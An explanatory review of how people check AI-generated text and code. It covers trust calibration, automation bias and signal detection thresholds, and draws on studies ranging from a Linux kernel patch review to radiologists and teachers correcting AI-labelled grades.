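# How people judge AI outputs: trust, acceptance thresholds and tolerance of familiar machine errors

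## What happens when a person checks a machine's output

People who check AI output mostly compare it with what they already know. A programmer reads code from a language model (an AI system that generates text and code) and decides whether it is good enough, and an office worker skims a machine-made summary before sending it on. Neither has a list of correct answers to check against. Research on this kind of checking began before language models, in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers there studied people using autopilots and plant controllers. Psychologists later studied when people accept or refuse advice from algorithms, and computer scientists now run similar experiments with AI-written text and code. Much of this research is about how people decide that an output is good enough and how they learn how far to trust a system. It is less clear whether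 long use makes them easier to satisfy.

### One patch, from output to verdict

Developers change the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, by submitting patches, which the maintainer responsible for that part of the code accepts or sends back. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports a June 2025 conference talk in which the kernel developer Sasha Levin said that a language model had written all of a patch credited to him in version 6.15, including the changelog. The patch moved a hash table (a structure for looking up entries quickly) from one programming interface to another. The new interface takes the table's size as an exponent of two, so the model changed 128 to 7. It also removed an operation that the new interface made unnecessary. Levin reviewed and tested the code, and judged it correct and efficient.

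The patch also removed the marker `__read_mostly`, which identifies a variable that rarely changes so that the build tools can store it where the processor reads it fastest. The maintainer who had accepted the patch, posting as nevets (2025), explained in *ReviewGPT*, a comment under Corbet's article, that he had missed the removal because he thought Levin had written the code and was unlikely to remove the marker without mentioning it. At first he thought the removal was a bug, since the table changes only at boot or when a module loads or unloads. He then reasoned that the marker could probably go, because the table is used only for trace output, where speed is not critical. He still thought the removal belonged in a separate patch.

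### Knowledge, effort and threshold

The result of that check depended on what the maintainer knew, how hard he looked, and how much it would have taken to make him object.

He had the knowledge to argue for and against the missing marker in a few lines once he considered it. Other checkers lack the knowledge they need, and looking harder does not help them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers who oversee AI agents, used a task in which a function merges overlapping class times in a room. The correct version merges two classes only if the next one starts before the current one ends (`<`). The faulty version also merges them if the next one starts exactly when the current one ends (`<=`), so a class that ends at ten and another that starts at ten become one. The faulty code runs and passes its automatic checks. To catch the fault, a reader must keep in mind that back-to-back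 classes should stay separate. Someone who has never thought about that case can reread the line many times without noticing anything wrong. A second faulty version returns nothing and fails the checks immediately.

People easily mistake effort in checking for the knowledge that checking requires. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) surveyed university students and found that 91.6% endorsed verifying AI output, but the students reported less growth in their ability to evaluate its accuracy. One described going to authoritative sources for data and citations despite limited confidence in judging the output, and another stressed that checking takes knowledge of the discipline. These self-reports show what students believe about their checking, not how many errors they catch. The gap between the two answers is still informative, because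 students who only wanted to look diligent would presumably have claimed the ability as well.

Reviewers also have limited time. Levin said that keeping the kernel's stable versions up to date means reviewing around 100 patches every day, of which perhaps five or ten are suitable. Nobody reads every line of that many patches with equal care, so reviewers need some way to decide where to look. The maintainer decided by considering who had written the code. Readers of Corbet's article argued over whether authorship should matter. One, drago01, held that the tool behind a patch is largely irrelevant because review exists to establish whether the patch is correct. Another, excors, answered that reviewers have learned over years of debugging to look for the errors that people of good faith typically make, and that language models make different ones. The maintainer's account favours excors, but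 it is weak evidence because it is one man's recollection of why he missed something. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports that the model's role surprised the maintainer. He had trusted a colleague and extended that trust to code the colleague had not written, which is different from having too much faith in AI.

The acceptance threshold is how strong the signs of error must be before a person rejects or corrects an output. One reader may suspect that a sentence is wrong but let it stand because it doesn't matter enough to justify the time needed to check it, while another with the same suspicion sends the text back. Where the threshold should be depends partly on how serious each kind of mistake would be and how often errors occur. The kernel maintainer's threshold for unexplained changes seems to have been low, since he wanted even a probably harmless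 removal split out. This made no difference here because a threshold applies only to things the checker has noticed.

### Checking without an answer key

In an experiment, the researcher usually knows the ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of the person checking. The researcher can plant errors and measure the checker's catch rate (the share of wrong outputs they flag) and false alarms (correct outputs they flag as wrong). In ordinary use, neither can be measured this way, because the only reference is the person's own judgment and the errors they miss go uncounted.

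If a system gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its user can recognise only 4 of those errors, it will look 96% reliable to that user, unless the other 6 cause trouble that the user later traces back to them. A system that made only the 4 recognisable errors would look just as reliable, and so would one that made far more errors the user can't recognise. A user who sees no mistakes for a month can't tell from that alone whether the system is good or they are missing its errors.

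Even when a discrepancy is visible, it may not be clearly right or wrong. The maintainer first considered the missing marker a bug, then a probably harmless change that should have been made separately, though the code stayed the same. He was still working out what the standard should be for this variable. This is fairly common in expert review, and it makes it harder to count the errors he missed.

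### From control rooms to trust

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described much of this difficulty in chemical plants and flight decks, where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched it. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including noticing when the computer goes wrong. Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers can add alarms, but then somebody must notice when the alarms fail, and operators will not monitor a system well after it has run acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

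Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is a poor basis for accepting the computer's. A company installs the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, weighing more factors than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem "acceptable". Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task". Skills also fade with disuse, and she suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the experience of people who had once run them by hand. She recommended that the computer work by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient, and that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She also warned that checking adds work, citing a study in which computer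 assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Bainbridge was mostly concerned with people who fail to catch the machine's errors. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley described both this failure and its opposite, calling overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of useful automation "disuse". They found that disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which often occur because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events without considering how rare the event is. They also described "abuse", in which the fault lies with designers and managers, who automate a task without regard for human performance and leave the operator to do whatever remains.

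In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See argued that trust explains much of why people misuse some systems and disuse others. As an example of misuse, they described the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also described paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system provides. A manager trusts an AI tool if they believe it summarises reports well, and relies on it when they forward its summary.

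Trust and reliance do not always match. Lee and See placed trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and other factors intervene along the way. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. An employee with a deadline may forward a summary that she does not much trust. An experimenter who records only how often people accept a system's advice has therefore measured reliance, and cannot simply report it as trust.

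Trust calibration is the match between how reliable a person believes a system to be and how reliable it is. Someone who expects about one wrong answer in ten from a system that errs one time in ten has calibrated trust. Lee and See called trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also described trust as having poor resolution when it barely changes despite large differences in capability, as when a user is about as confident in a weak translation tool as in an excellent one. Trust has poor functional specificity when a person trusts the system as a whole instead of judging each function separately. For example, a user may trust a model's citations because it corrects grammar flawlessly.

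### Failures in both directions

In AI research, overreliance has come to mean accepting wrong outputs. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking language-model answers in food science, uses the word in roughly this sense. For example, a lawyer who files a brief citing a court case that a model invented has overrelied on the model. The term describes the outcome but not how the person came to accept the output.

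A person checking a machine's output may show automation bias, which means favouring an automated suggestion over available contrary evidence. For example, a driver may see a sign closing the road but still turn where the navigation system indicates. Complacency means reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked, as when an accounts clerk stops checking totals against the original invoices after months of correct results. The two overlap a good deal in practice.

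Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a preference for a human's judgment even when the algorithm's is at least as good. It often appears after a person has seen the algorithm err. For example, a sales forecaster might abandon a statistical model after one bad month and return to personal guesses, which have a worse record. The term doesn't cover refusing a system that is worse than the alternative.

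Habituation is a weakening of the response to a stimulus caused by its repetition. A user who no longer notices the line "AI can make mistakes" beneath every answer has habituated to it. Complacency involves an expectation, justified or not, that the system works. Habituation requires only repetition, so users stop noticing the warning whether they think the system is poor or excellent.

### When the output is text or code

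The operators Bainbridge described had target values. A display could show the tolerance band for a temperature, and a reading outside it was a fault. An essay, a summary or a legal memo has no such band because many different versions would be acceptable, so the checker must work out what a good one would contain while reading the one on the screen. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) describes such evaluation as cognitively demanding and points out that researchers still know little about why and how everyday users check. Most of the older evidence comes from trained operators whose job was to monitor, so it needs some care when applied to a person who asks a chatbot about a tax form.

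Errors have also become harder to spot. The class-scheduling function with `<=` looks as finished as the correct one, and a false sentence from a language model is usually as fluent as a true one. Presentation can make errors even harder to spot. *VArify* cites work by Li and colleagues in which even specialists in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) could over-trust incorrect model outputs that came with helpful-looking visualisations.

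Checking text is easier in one respect than monitoring a chemical reaction, because the text doesn't change while someone reads it. A reader can in principle check every claim. But models write faster than people read, and the time available for each item shrinks as the number of items grows. Kernel developers in Corbet's second article worried about this. David Hildenbrand objected that the community could not complain about overloaded maintainers while encouraging people to send them more machine-made patches.

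### Four meanings of "lower standards"

The claim that long use of AI lowers a checker's standards could mean any of four things. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 AI-written summaries a month, 20 of them wrong. She flags 15 of the wrong ones in January but only 8 in June. Her catch rate has fallen from 75% to 40%, but we can't tell from that drop alone what changed.

| What changed | What happens at her desk | Evidence that would point to it |
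|---|---|---|
| Less checking effort | She skims, or stops opening the source documents | She spends less time per summary, and her catch rate recovers when she reads at the old pace |
| A more lenient threshold | She has a doubt and lets the summary through | She flags fewer correct summaries too, and can name the doubt when asked |
| Poorer noticing | She reads as carefully as before and nothing strikes her | Her time per summary holds steady, and she flags as many correct summaries as before, or more |
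| A changed idea of what counts as an error | She sees the discrepancy and considers it fine | Shown the same summary again, she describes the discrepancy and defends it |

Poorer noticing is a loss of sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, whatever their threshold. It partly depends on effort, since people who look for less time usually notice less. It is listed separately because it can also happen at constant effort, for instance when an unpractised skill has faded or when the system starts to make unfamiliar kinds of errors. Criteria drift is a change, during the evaluation itself, in what the evaluator counts as an error. It is not always a decline. An analyst who used to flag every rounded figure and now accepts rounding in a one-page summary may have learned what the summary is for.

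The remedies also differ. More time per item would help an analyst who skims but do little for one who has decided that rounded figures are acceptable. A list of the system's typical errors might help an analyst who no longer notices them, but one who notices and accepts them doesn't need it.

The claim that people check less after a system has worked well many times is easily confused with the claim that they grow tolerant of errors they have seen before. The first is about effort, and the second is about the acceptance threshold or what counts as an error. Under either claim, the analyst would flag fewer wrong summaries in June, so a study that reports only her catch rate cannot distinguish between them.

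## How the threshold for accepting an output is set

To find out why the analyst's catch rate fell from 75% to 40%, a researcher also needs to know how often she raised false alarms. Signal detection theory uses the two rates to measure her sensitivity and her acceptance threshold separately. Psychologists apply it to yes-or-no judgments on uncertain evidence, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it to study people who oversee AI and have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes up the idea and adds that overseers must first be able to notice the relevant cues, which a poor interface, too little time or a lack of training can prevent. Both works offer theoretical frameworks, and the experimental evidence on thresholds comes mostly from other kinds of checking,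 such as reading X-rays.

### Two overlapping curves

Suppose the analyst could put a number on how suspicious each summary seems to her. A strange date or a total that looks too high raises the number. Some correct summaries look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so each kind produces a range of numbers. The theory usually assumes that both ranges follow bell curves of the same width. The curve for correct summaries is centred on 0, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The curve for wrong summaries is centred on a higher number, because they look more suspicious on average.

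The theory measures sensitivity by d' (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. When d' is 0, the curves coincide and the analyst can only guess. When d' is 1.5, she does much better than chance, but the curves still overlap a good deal.

She also needs an acceptance threshold, the level of suspicion above which she flags a summary. Her catch rate is the share of wrong summaries above the threshold, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct summaries above it. Both rates fall when she raises the threshold and rise when she lowers it. She can catch more errors without raising more false alarms only if d' increases.

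Researchers often give the position of the cut-off as c, its distance from the point midway between the two centres. A positive c means that the checker is reluctant to flag, which the literature calls "conservative", and a negative c means that she flags readily, or "liberally". Both measures follow from the two observed rates:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

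Here z(r) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share r of the curve below it.

The analyst reads 80 correct summaries a month. Suppose she wrongly flagged 16 of them (20%) in January. With her catch rate of 75%, that gives a d' of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.1. If by June she flags only 3 correct summaries, her d' is still about 1.5 but her c has risen to about 1.0. She can tell wrong from right as well as before but is more reluctant to object. If she still flags 16 in June, her d' has dropped to about 0.6, so she is noticing less. A drop in d' could come from skimming or from a faded skill, and a rise in c could come from leniency or from a changed idea of what counts as an error.

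### The best cut-off

The best place for the cut-off depends on how often the system errs and what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, F the cost of rejecting a correct output and M the cost of missing a wrong one. After looking at a summary, the analyst thinks it is wrong with probability P(wrong | evidence). If she accepts it, she can expect to lose that probability times M. If she flags it, she can expect to lose the remaining probability times F. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

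P(wrong | evidence) > F / (F + M)

F could be 1 and M could be 4 if, for example, a needless query wastes five minutes and a missed error takes twenty minutes to repair. She should then flag any summary that has more than a one-in-five chance of being wrong, even if she thinks it is probably right.

How suspicious a summary must look to reach one in five depends on p. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a summary is wrong after she has looked equal the odds beforehand, p/(1−p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio expresses how many times more common such evidence is among wrong outputs than among correct ones. Putting this into the first inequality gives the rule in terms of evidence:

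likelihood ratio > ((1−p)/p) × (F/M)

When 20% of summaries are wrong, the right-hand side is 4 × ¼ = 1, so she should flag any summary that looks even slightly more like a wrong one than a correct one. When 2% are wrong, the right-hand side is 49 × ¼ = 12.25, and she needs much stronger signs of error before flagging one. With d' = 1.5, the likelihood ratio at suspicion level x is e^(1.5x − 1.125), so the best cut-off rises from 0.75 to about 2.42.

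The table gives results for 1,000 outputs, including results for checkers who are mistaken about the error rate. The total penalty adds 4 for each missed error and 1 for each needless rejection.

| True error rate | Error rate the checker assumes | Catch rate | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 77% | 45 | 181 | 363 |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 16 | 8 | 73 |
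| 20% | 2% | 18% | 164 | 6 | 663 |
| 2% | 20% | 77% | 5 | 222 | 240 |

A lower catch rate can be a rational response to a better system. If the system improves from 20% errors to 2%, the best checker's catch rate falls from 77% to 18%, even though her sensitivity is the same and she still flags at a one-in-five chance of error. She also misses fewer errors in total, because there are fewer to miss. If she kept her old cut-off for how suspicious an output must look, she would catch about 12 more errors but reject over 200 more correct outputs, at a total cost of 240. Accepting all 1,000 outputs without looking would cost only 80.

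The checker who assumes a 2% error rate when the true rate is 20% catches 18% of errors, the same share as the well-informed checker with the better system, but she lets 164 errors through. The two checkers differ in how well their trust is calibrated. She might have learned the 2% figure from routine reports and applied it to a kind of document that the model handles much worse. People have to estimate p from experience, and their estimates leave out the errors they miss.

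A checker with no relevant knowledge (d' = 0) can't tell good outputs from bad by reading them, so under this rule she does best to accept everything when p is below 20% and reject everything when p is above 20%. This is close to what Bainbridge meant when she called the human monitor's task impossible.

### Whether a close reading is worth the time

So far the analyst has looked at every summary for free. In practice a close reading has a cost, C. If it is certain to reveal any error, then compared with accepting the summary unread it pays only when

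p × M > C

If a missed error loses the reader twenty minutes, it is worth spending up to four minutes on a close reading when 20% of summaries are wrong, but only up to 24 seconds when 2% are wrong, which is hardly enough time to open the source documents. A more accurate system therefore gives users a good reason to check less closely, whether or not it also changes their cut-off for accepting a summary.

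Close readings can miss errors. If a close reading finds the error with probability r, the condition becomes p × r × M > C. When the reader lacks the knowledge to recognise the fault, as in the class-scheduling example, r is near zero, and extra reading time is wasted however high the stakes.

A quick glance can help a reader decide whether to check an output. If something in a summary raises the estimated chance of error from 2% to 10%, two minutes of reading become worthwhile. The kernel maintainer used the author's name as a quick sign of whether to check, and was misled.

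M is also the loss as the reader sees it. An employee who forwards a faulty summary to another department may never have to spend the twenty minutes repairing it, so skipping the check can make sense for her while wasting the organisation's time.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

The formulas describe an ideal checker, whereas Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested real people. Participants searched for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect with road hazards, skin lesions and luggage. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment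 in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-rayed bags. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one and about 40% of the same weapons when 2% did.

Trained experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the routine work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

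Evans and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. Each inserted case went to only one radiologist, and the laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the frequency of cancer. They think lower motivation in the clinic is unlikely to explain the result, since the patients there appeared to be real.

False alarms were lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, though the difference could be due to chance. With the formulas above, these rates give a c of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, with a d' of 1.4 and 1.8. The radiologists seem to have been more reluctant to flag in the clinic, and they may also have noticed less, although pooling several readers' answers makes these estimates rough. If the weight given to each kind of error stayed the same and d' were 1.5, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1% would move the best cut-off by about 3, but theirs moved by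 less than half a point. Perhaps they gave more weight to a missed cancer in the clinic, where M was a patient's health. Evans and colleagues consider caution about reporting rare events sensible in most of life but suspect that it serves people badly in cancer screening. In the terms used here, M would then be so large that radiologists should flag even faint signs.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether rarity changes the threshold or sensitivity. The threshold shifted strongly towards "nothing there", by 1.80 standard deviations on a scale that makes different studies comparable. Sensitivity differed by 0.13, too little to distinguish from zero. Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller than 1.80, because smaller studies reported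 larger effects, a pattern that can arise when weak results go unpublished. Usable data were also available for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met the paper's criteria. But even if the shift were much smaller, the threshold would still change more than sensitivity.

Effort seems to change as well. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account of the effect that includes a second threshold, for when to stop searching. On this account, a reader who almost never finds anything demands more evidence before raising an alarm and also gives up sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to drifting attention, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets present on 10% or 50% of trials. In the data, such lapses can partly pass for greater reluctance to flag, because someone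 who answers "nothing there" without really looking catches fewer targets and also raises fewer false alarms.

Most of these tasks involve finding an object in a picture, which is quite different from judging a paragraph. Checking identity documents is more similar, because the checker normally lets the person through. *You shall not pass* found evidence that people need less information to conclude that two faces match as mismatches between faces and documents become rarer. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the effect of rarity, as the formula would predict if a reward for finding rare targets raises M.

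People are more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears, even when targets overall are common. In a luggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a person who checks AI-written reports may notice clumsy phrasing, which turns up daily, but miss the one invented court case of the year, even if the overall error rate is 10%.

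### A category can widen as its members become rare

People sometimes respond to rarity in the opposite way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. For half the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other students' judgments stayed the same.

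The first experiment had only 21 usable participants, but the result held up in further studies that tried to prevent it. It still appeared when students were told that blue dots would become rarer, and when they were asked to be consistent, even with a $10 bonus for each of the five most consistent students. When blue dots became more common instead, students called a narrower range of shades blue.

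In the last of the seven studies, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short written research proposals. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one in which participants receive a plant that is presented as a remedy for itching but in fact causes it.

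If people judge AI output in the same way, a better system would make them stricter. An analyst who used to spend her time catching invented figures might, once the system stops producing them, start rejecting summaries for a slightly optimistic tone she used to accept. This would be a form of criteria drift, and it would contradict the claim that long use makes people easier to satisfy.

Levari and colleagues could not calculate d' and c in the usual way, because there is no correct answer to whether a bluish-purple dot is blue or a doubtful proposal is acceptable. The same problem affects some of the outputs that Langer and colleagues want overseers to detect. A total can be checked against the correct figure, but whether an output is unfair may depend on a standard that people dispute, and a researcher must then choose the standard before counting misses.

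### What decides between the two effects

When a target becomes rare, one effect makes people less inclined to flag it and the other makes them more inclined. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced much of the difference to whether people are told if each answer was right. They repeated the dot experiment online, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, and analysed data from 51 people who each did the task both with and without feedback. Once blue dots became rare, participants called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they didn't. Their sensitivity stayed much the same.

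Lyu and colleagues explain the result by what people know about their own answers. Without feedback, people know only how often they have answered "blue". When that answer becomes rare, they may suspect that they have grown too strict and compensate by saying it more often. With feedback, they can also see their mistakes. Since nearly all the dots are now purple, most mistakes are purple dots called blue, so people become more cautious about saying "blue". The experiment shows that feedback changes the direction of the shift, but it didn't measure this reasoning directly.

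Earlier learning also matters. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, participants who had first worked with feedback showed no widening when the feedback stopped. They seem to have kept the cautious standard they had just learned. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports similar carry-over in a large online study of skin lesions.

The cautious shift is more robust than widening. In the research that Caruso and colleagues review, feedback on each trial made the cautious shift considerably larger, but it also appeared in searches without feedback. In tests on cancerous blood cells and on road hazards, withholding feedback removed the cautious shift but did not reliably produce widening. Fingerprint examiners showed the same pattern in work that Lyu and colleagues cite. For skin lesions, the widening was weak. Widening therefore seems most likely when people sort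 items one at a time into a vaguely defined category and never learn the right answer. People are most likely to miss rare targets when the target is one definite thing among many others and they quickly find out how rare it is.

Checking AI output can involve both kinds of judgment on the same page. A checker may have to find an invented figure among correct ones, which is a definite error, and decide whether the tone is overconfident, which is a matter of degree. As the system improves, she could plausibly miss a larger share of the invented figures and object more often to the tone. Her total number of flags might then barely change, so tracking only that total would hide both changes.

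Feedback in ordinary work also falls between the laboratory conditions. An analyst hears about some of the errors she missed, when a client complains, but seldom learns that a summary she rejected was correct. Usually she hears nothing. Silence might act like the feedback that makes people slower to flag if she takes it as confirmation that the summary was right, but if she ignores it, she is closer to the participants who had no feedback. Lyu and colleagues noted that the effects of delayed or partial feedback still needed testing. Caruso and colleagues found only six estimates for feedback given as a summary after a block of trials, all from one publication, which showed no reliable effect on the threshold.

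## The accuracy people demand of machines and the errors they let through

To use the cut-off formula, people would have to put numbers on how bad a missed error and a needless rejection are, and few could. They can more easily say how accurate a system must be before they would use it. Researchers have asked people this about home alarms, email assistants and a hospital algorithm. The answers don't reliably predict which errors people correct when they see a wrong output.

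### Asking how good is good enough

Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, designed a survey to measure what accuracy people would accept in a given application. The survey describes a system and gives its accuracy as counts. In one version, the respondent imagines using a clothes dryer ten times in three months. An electricity monitor reports eight of those uses correctly and attributes the other two to another appliance. It also reports the dryer twice when something else was running. The respondent then rates on seven-point scales whether this accuracy would be acceptable, whether the system would be useful and whether they would start using it.

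The survey repeats these questions for 16 combinations of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's reports that are right, and recall is the share of real events that it reports. The electricity monitor scores 80% on both. From the answers, Kay and colleagues estimated a weight, α, for how much people care about precision relative to recall. In their first study, with 50 participants, this combination predicted acceptability best:

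score = precision^α × recall^(1−α)

An α of 0.5 means people mind missed events and false reports equally. Below 0.5, they mind missed events more, and above it they mind false reports more. The estimate was 0.49 for both the electricity monitor and an app that locates colleagues at work. It was 0.36 for a home alarm that texts the owner when a stranger enters, and 0.53 when the same alarm calls the police.

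With these weights, an alarm that sends a text scores 0.78 if it detects every intruder but half its alerts are false. It scores 0.64 if it never raises a false alert but misses half the intruders. If the alarm calls the police instead, the second detector scores slightly higher than the first, 0.72 to 0.69. Each detector is equally accurate in both uses, so accuracy alone doesn't determine whether it is good enough.

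Kay and colleagues also compared imagined systems with real ones. They asked 22 people in Seattle to rate the weather services they used. The researchers could check those services' rain forecasts against a year of records. The same people then rated one of their services again, imagining that it had various stated levels of accuracy. For equal accuracy, people found the real forecasts more acceptable than the imagined ones, and their ratings of real forecasts depended less on accuracy. Part of the reason may be that people had presumably stopped using services they found unacceptable. A list of counted errors may also look worse than the few times a person remembers being caught in the rain. Predictions of the real services' ratings from the survey answers were off by 0.93 points on average, only slightly better than the 1.09 from guessing the middle rating every time.

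### A smaller allowance for machines

At Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg University Hospital in Copenhagen, a newly installed algorithm for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient, in the opinion of a local expert. The team wondered what error rate it should accept from a low-risk diagnostic algorithm. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report that the radiology department's employees would, on average, accept errors in 6.8% of cases from AI and 11.3% from humans.

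Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that a general mistrust of AI could explain the difference, and that people may forgive a colleague more easily because they like them and have a working relationship with them. A stricter limit for AI could also be sensible, because a flaw in an algorithm may affect every patient with a certain feature at every hospital that uses it, whereas a tired radiologist's slip usually affects one patient.

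### Equal accuracy, unequal acceptance

A limit on the error rate also ignores which errors the system makes. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email assistant that highlights meeting requests and offers a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. Participants handled 20 emails with one of two versions, each of which was wrong about ten. One version highlighted eight emails by mistake and missed two requests, while the other highlighted two by mistake and missed eight.

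Kocielnik and colleagues found that, among 325 participants, those who had the version with more mistaken highlights gave it an average acceptance rating of 5.65 out of 7, while those who had the version that missed more requests gave theirs 5.12. The first group also put their version's accuracy at about 71%, against 58% in the second group. The researchers had expected people to prefer the version with fewer mistaken highlights, as practitioners tended to assume.

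Kocielnik and colleagues think the effort of recovering from each error explains this. A user can ignore a mistaken highlight, but has to find a missed request by reading closely and then schedule the meeting by hand. The researchers did not vary this effort, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The inboxes also differed. Each version correctly highlighted five requests, but one inbox contained seven and the other thirteen, so the group with thirteen had more meetings to arrange. The accuracy question may have contributed too. Its scale ran from never to always detecting meetings correctly, and some participants may have taken it to ask what share of the requests the assistant had found, which was 71% for one version and 38% for the other.

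Before using the assistant, people expected it to be right about 75% of the time. Kocielnik and colleagues tried to prepare them with a gauge showing 50% accuracy, examples of how the assistant recognises a request, or a slider for making it highlight more or less. In a separate study, people who had seen the gauge still expected 68% accuracy, compared with 79% among those who had not. In the email task, preparation raised acceptance of the version that missed requests from 4.56 to 5.23, but had no reliable effect on acceptance of the other version or of the two combined. It also did not detectably change how accurately or quickly people handled the emails.

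Experience with a model can also change how much its stated accuracy influences people. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments that measured how often laypeople changed their predictions to match a model's, and how much they said they trusted it. The model's stated accuracy on test data and the accuracy people observed in use affected both measures, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change with the observed accuracy.

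### A wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers across Greece a wrong output and measured how much of the error the teachers removed. They randomly assigned the teachers to four versions of an online task. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a score of 5 out of 10.

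Teachers saw a score of 5, which was always three points off. It was too low in the harsh version, where the student had four answers right and deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where the student had one right and deserved 2. A label attributed the score to either a human colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade.

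| Score shown | Fair grade | Average distance, human label | Average distance, AI label | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining unfairness by an estimated 0.30 points, 22% more than the 1.38 points left under the human label. That estimate adjusts for differences between teachers, such as subject, county and experience. Without the adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The average doesn't show whether more teachers kept the 5 or teachers raised it by less.

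When the score was too lenient, Goulas and colleagues found no reliable difference between the labels. The confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, so this result alone doesn't show that the label made no difference. In an analysis of both versions together, however, the AI label mattered more for harsh scores.

The label had a modest effect compared with the error teachers left uncorrected. Under either label, their final grades were still, on average, about half of the original three points away from the fair grade when the score was harsh, and more than that when it was lenient. It is unclear how much of this the suggested 5 caused, because no group graded the same work without a suggested score. Some teachers may have disagreed that four correct answers out of five deserve exactly 8. Moving the fair grade by a point in either direction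 did not change the finding about the AI label.

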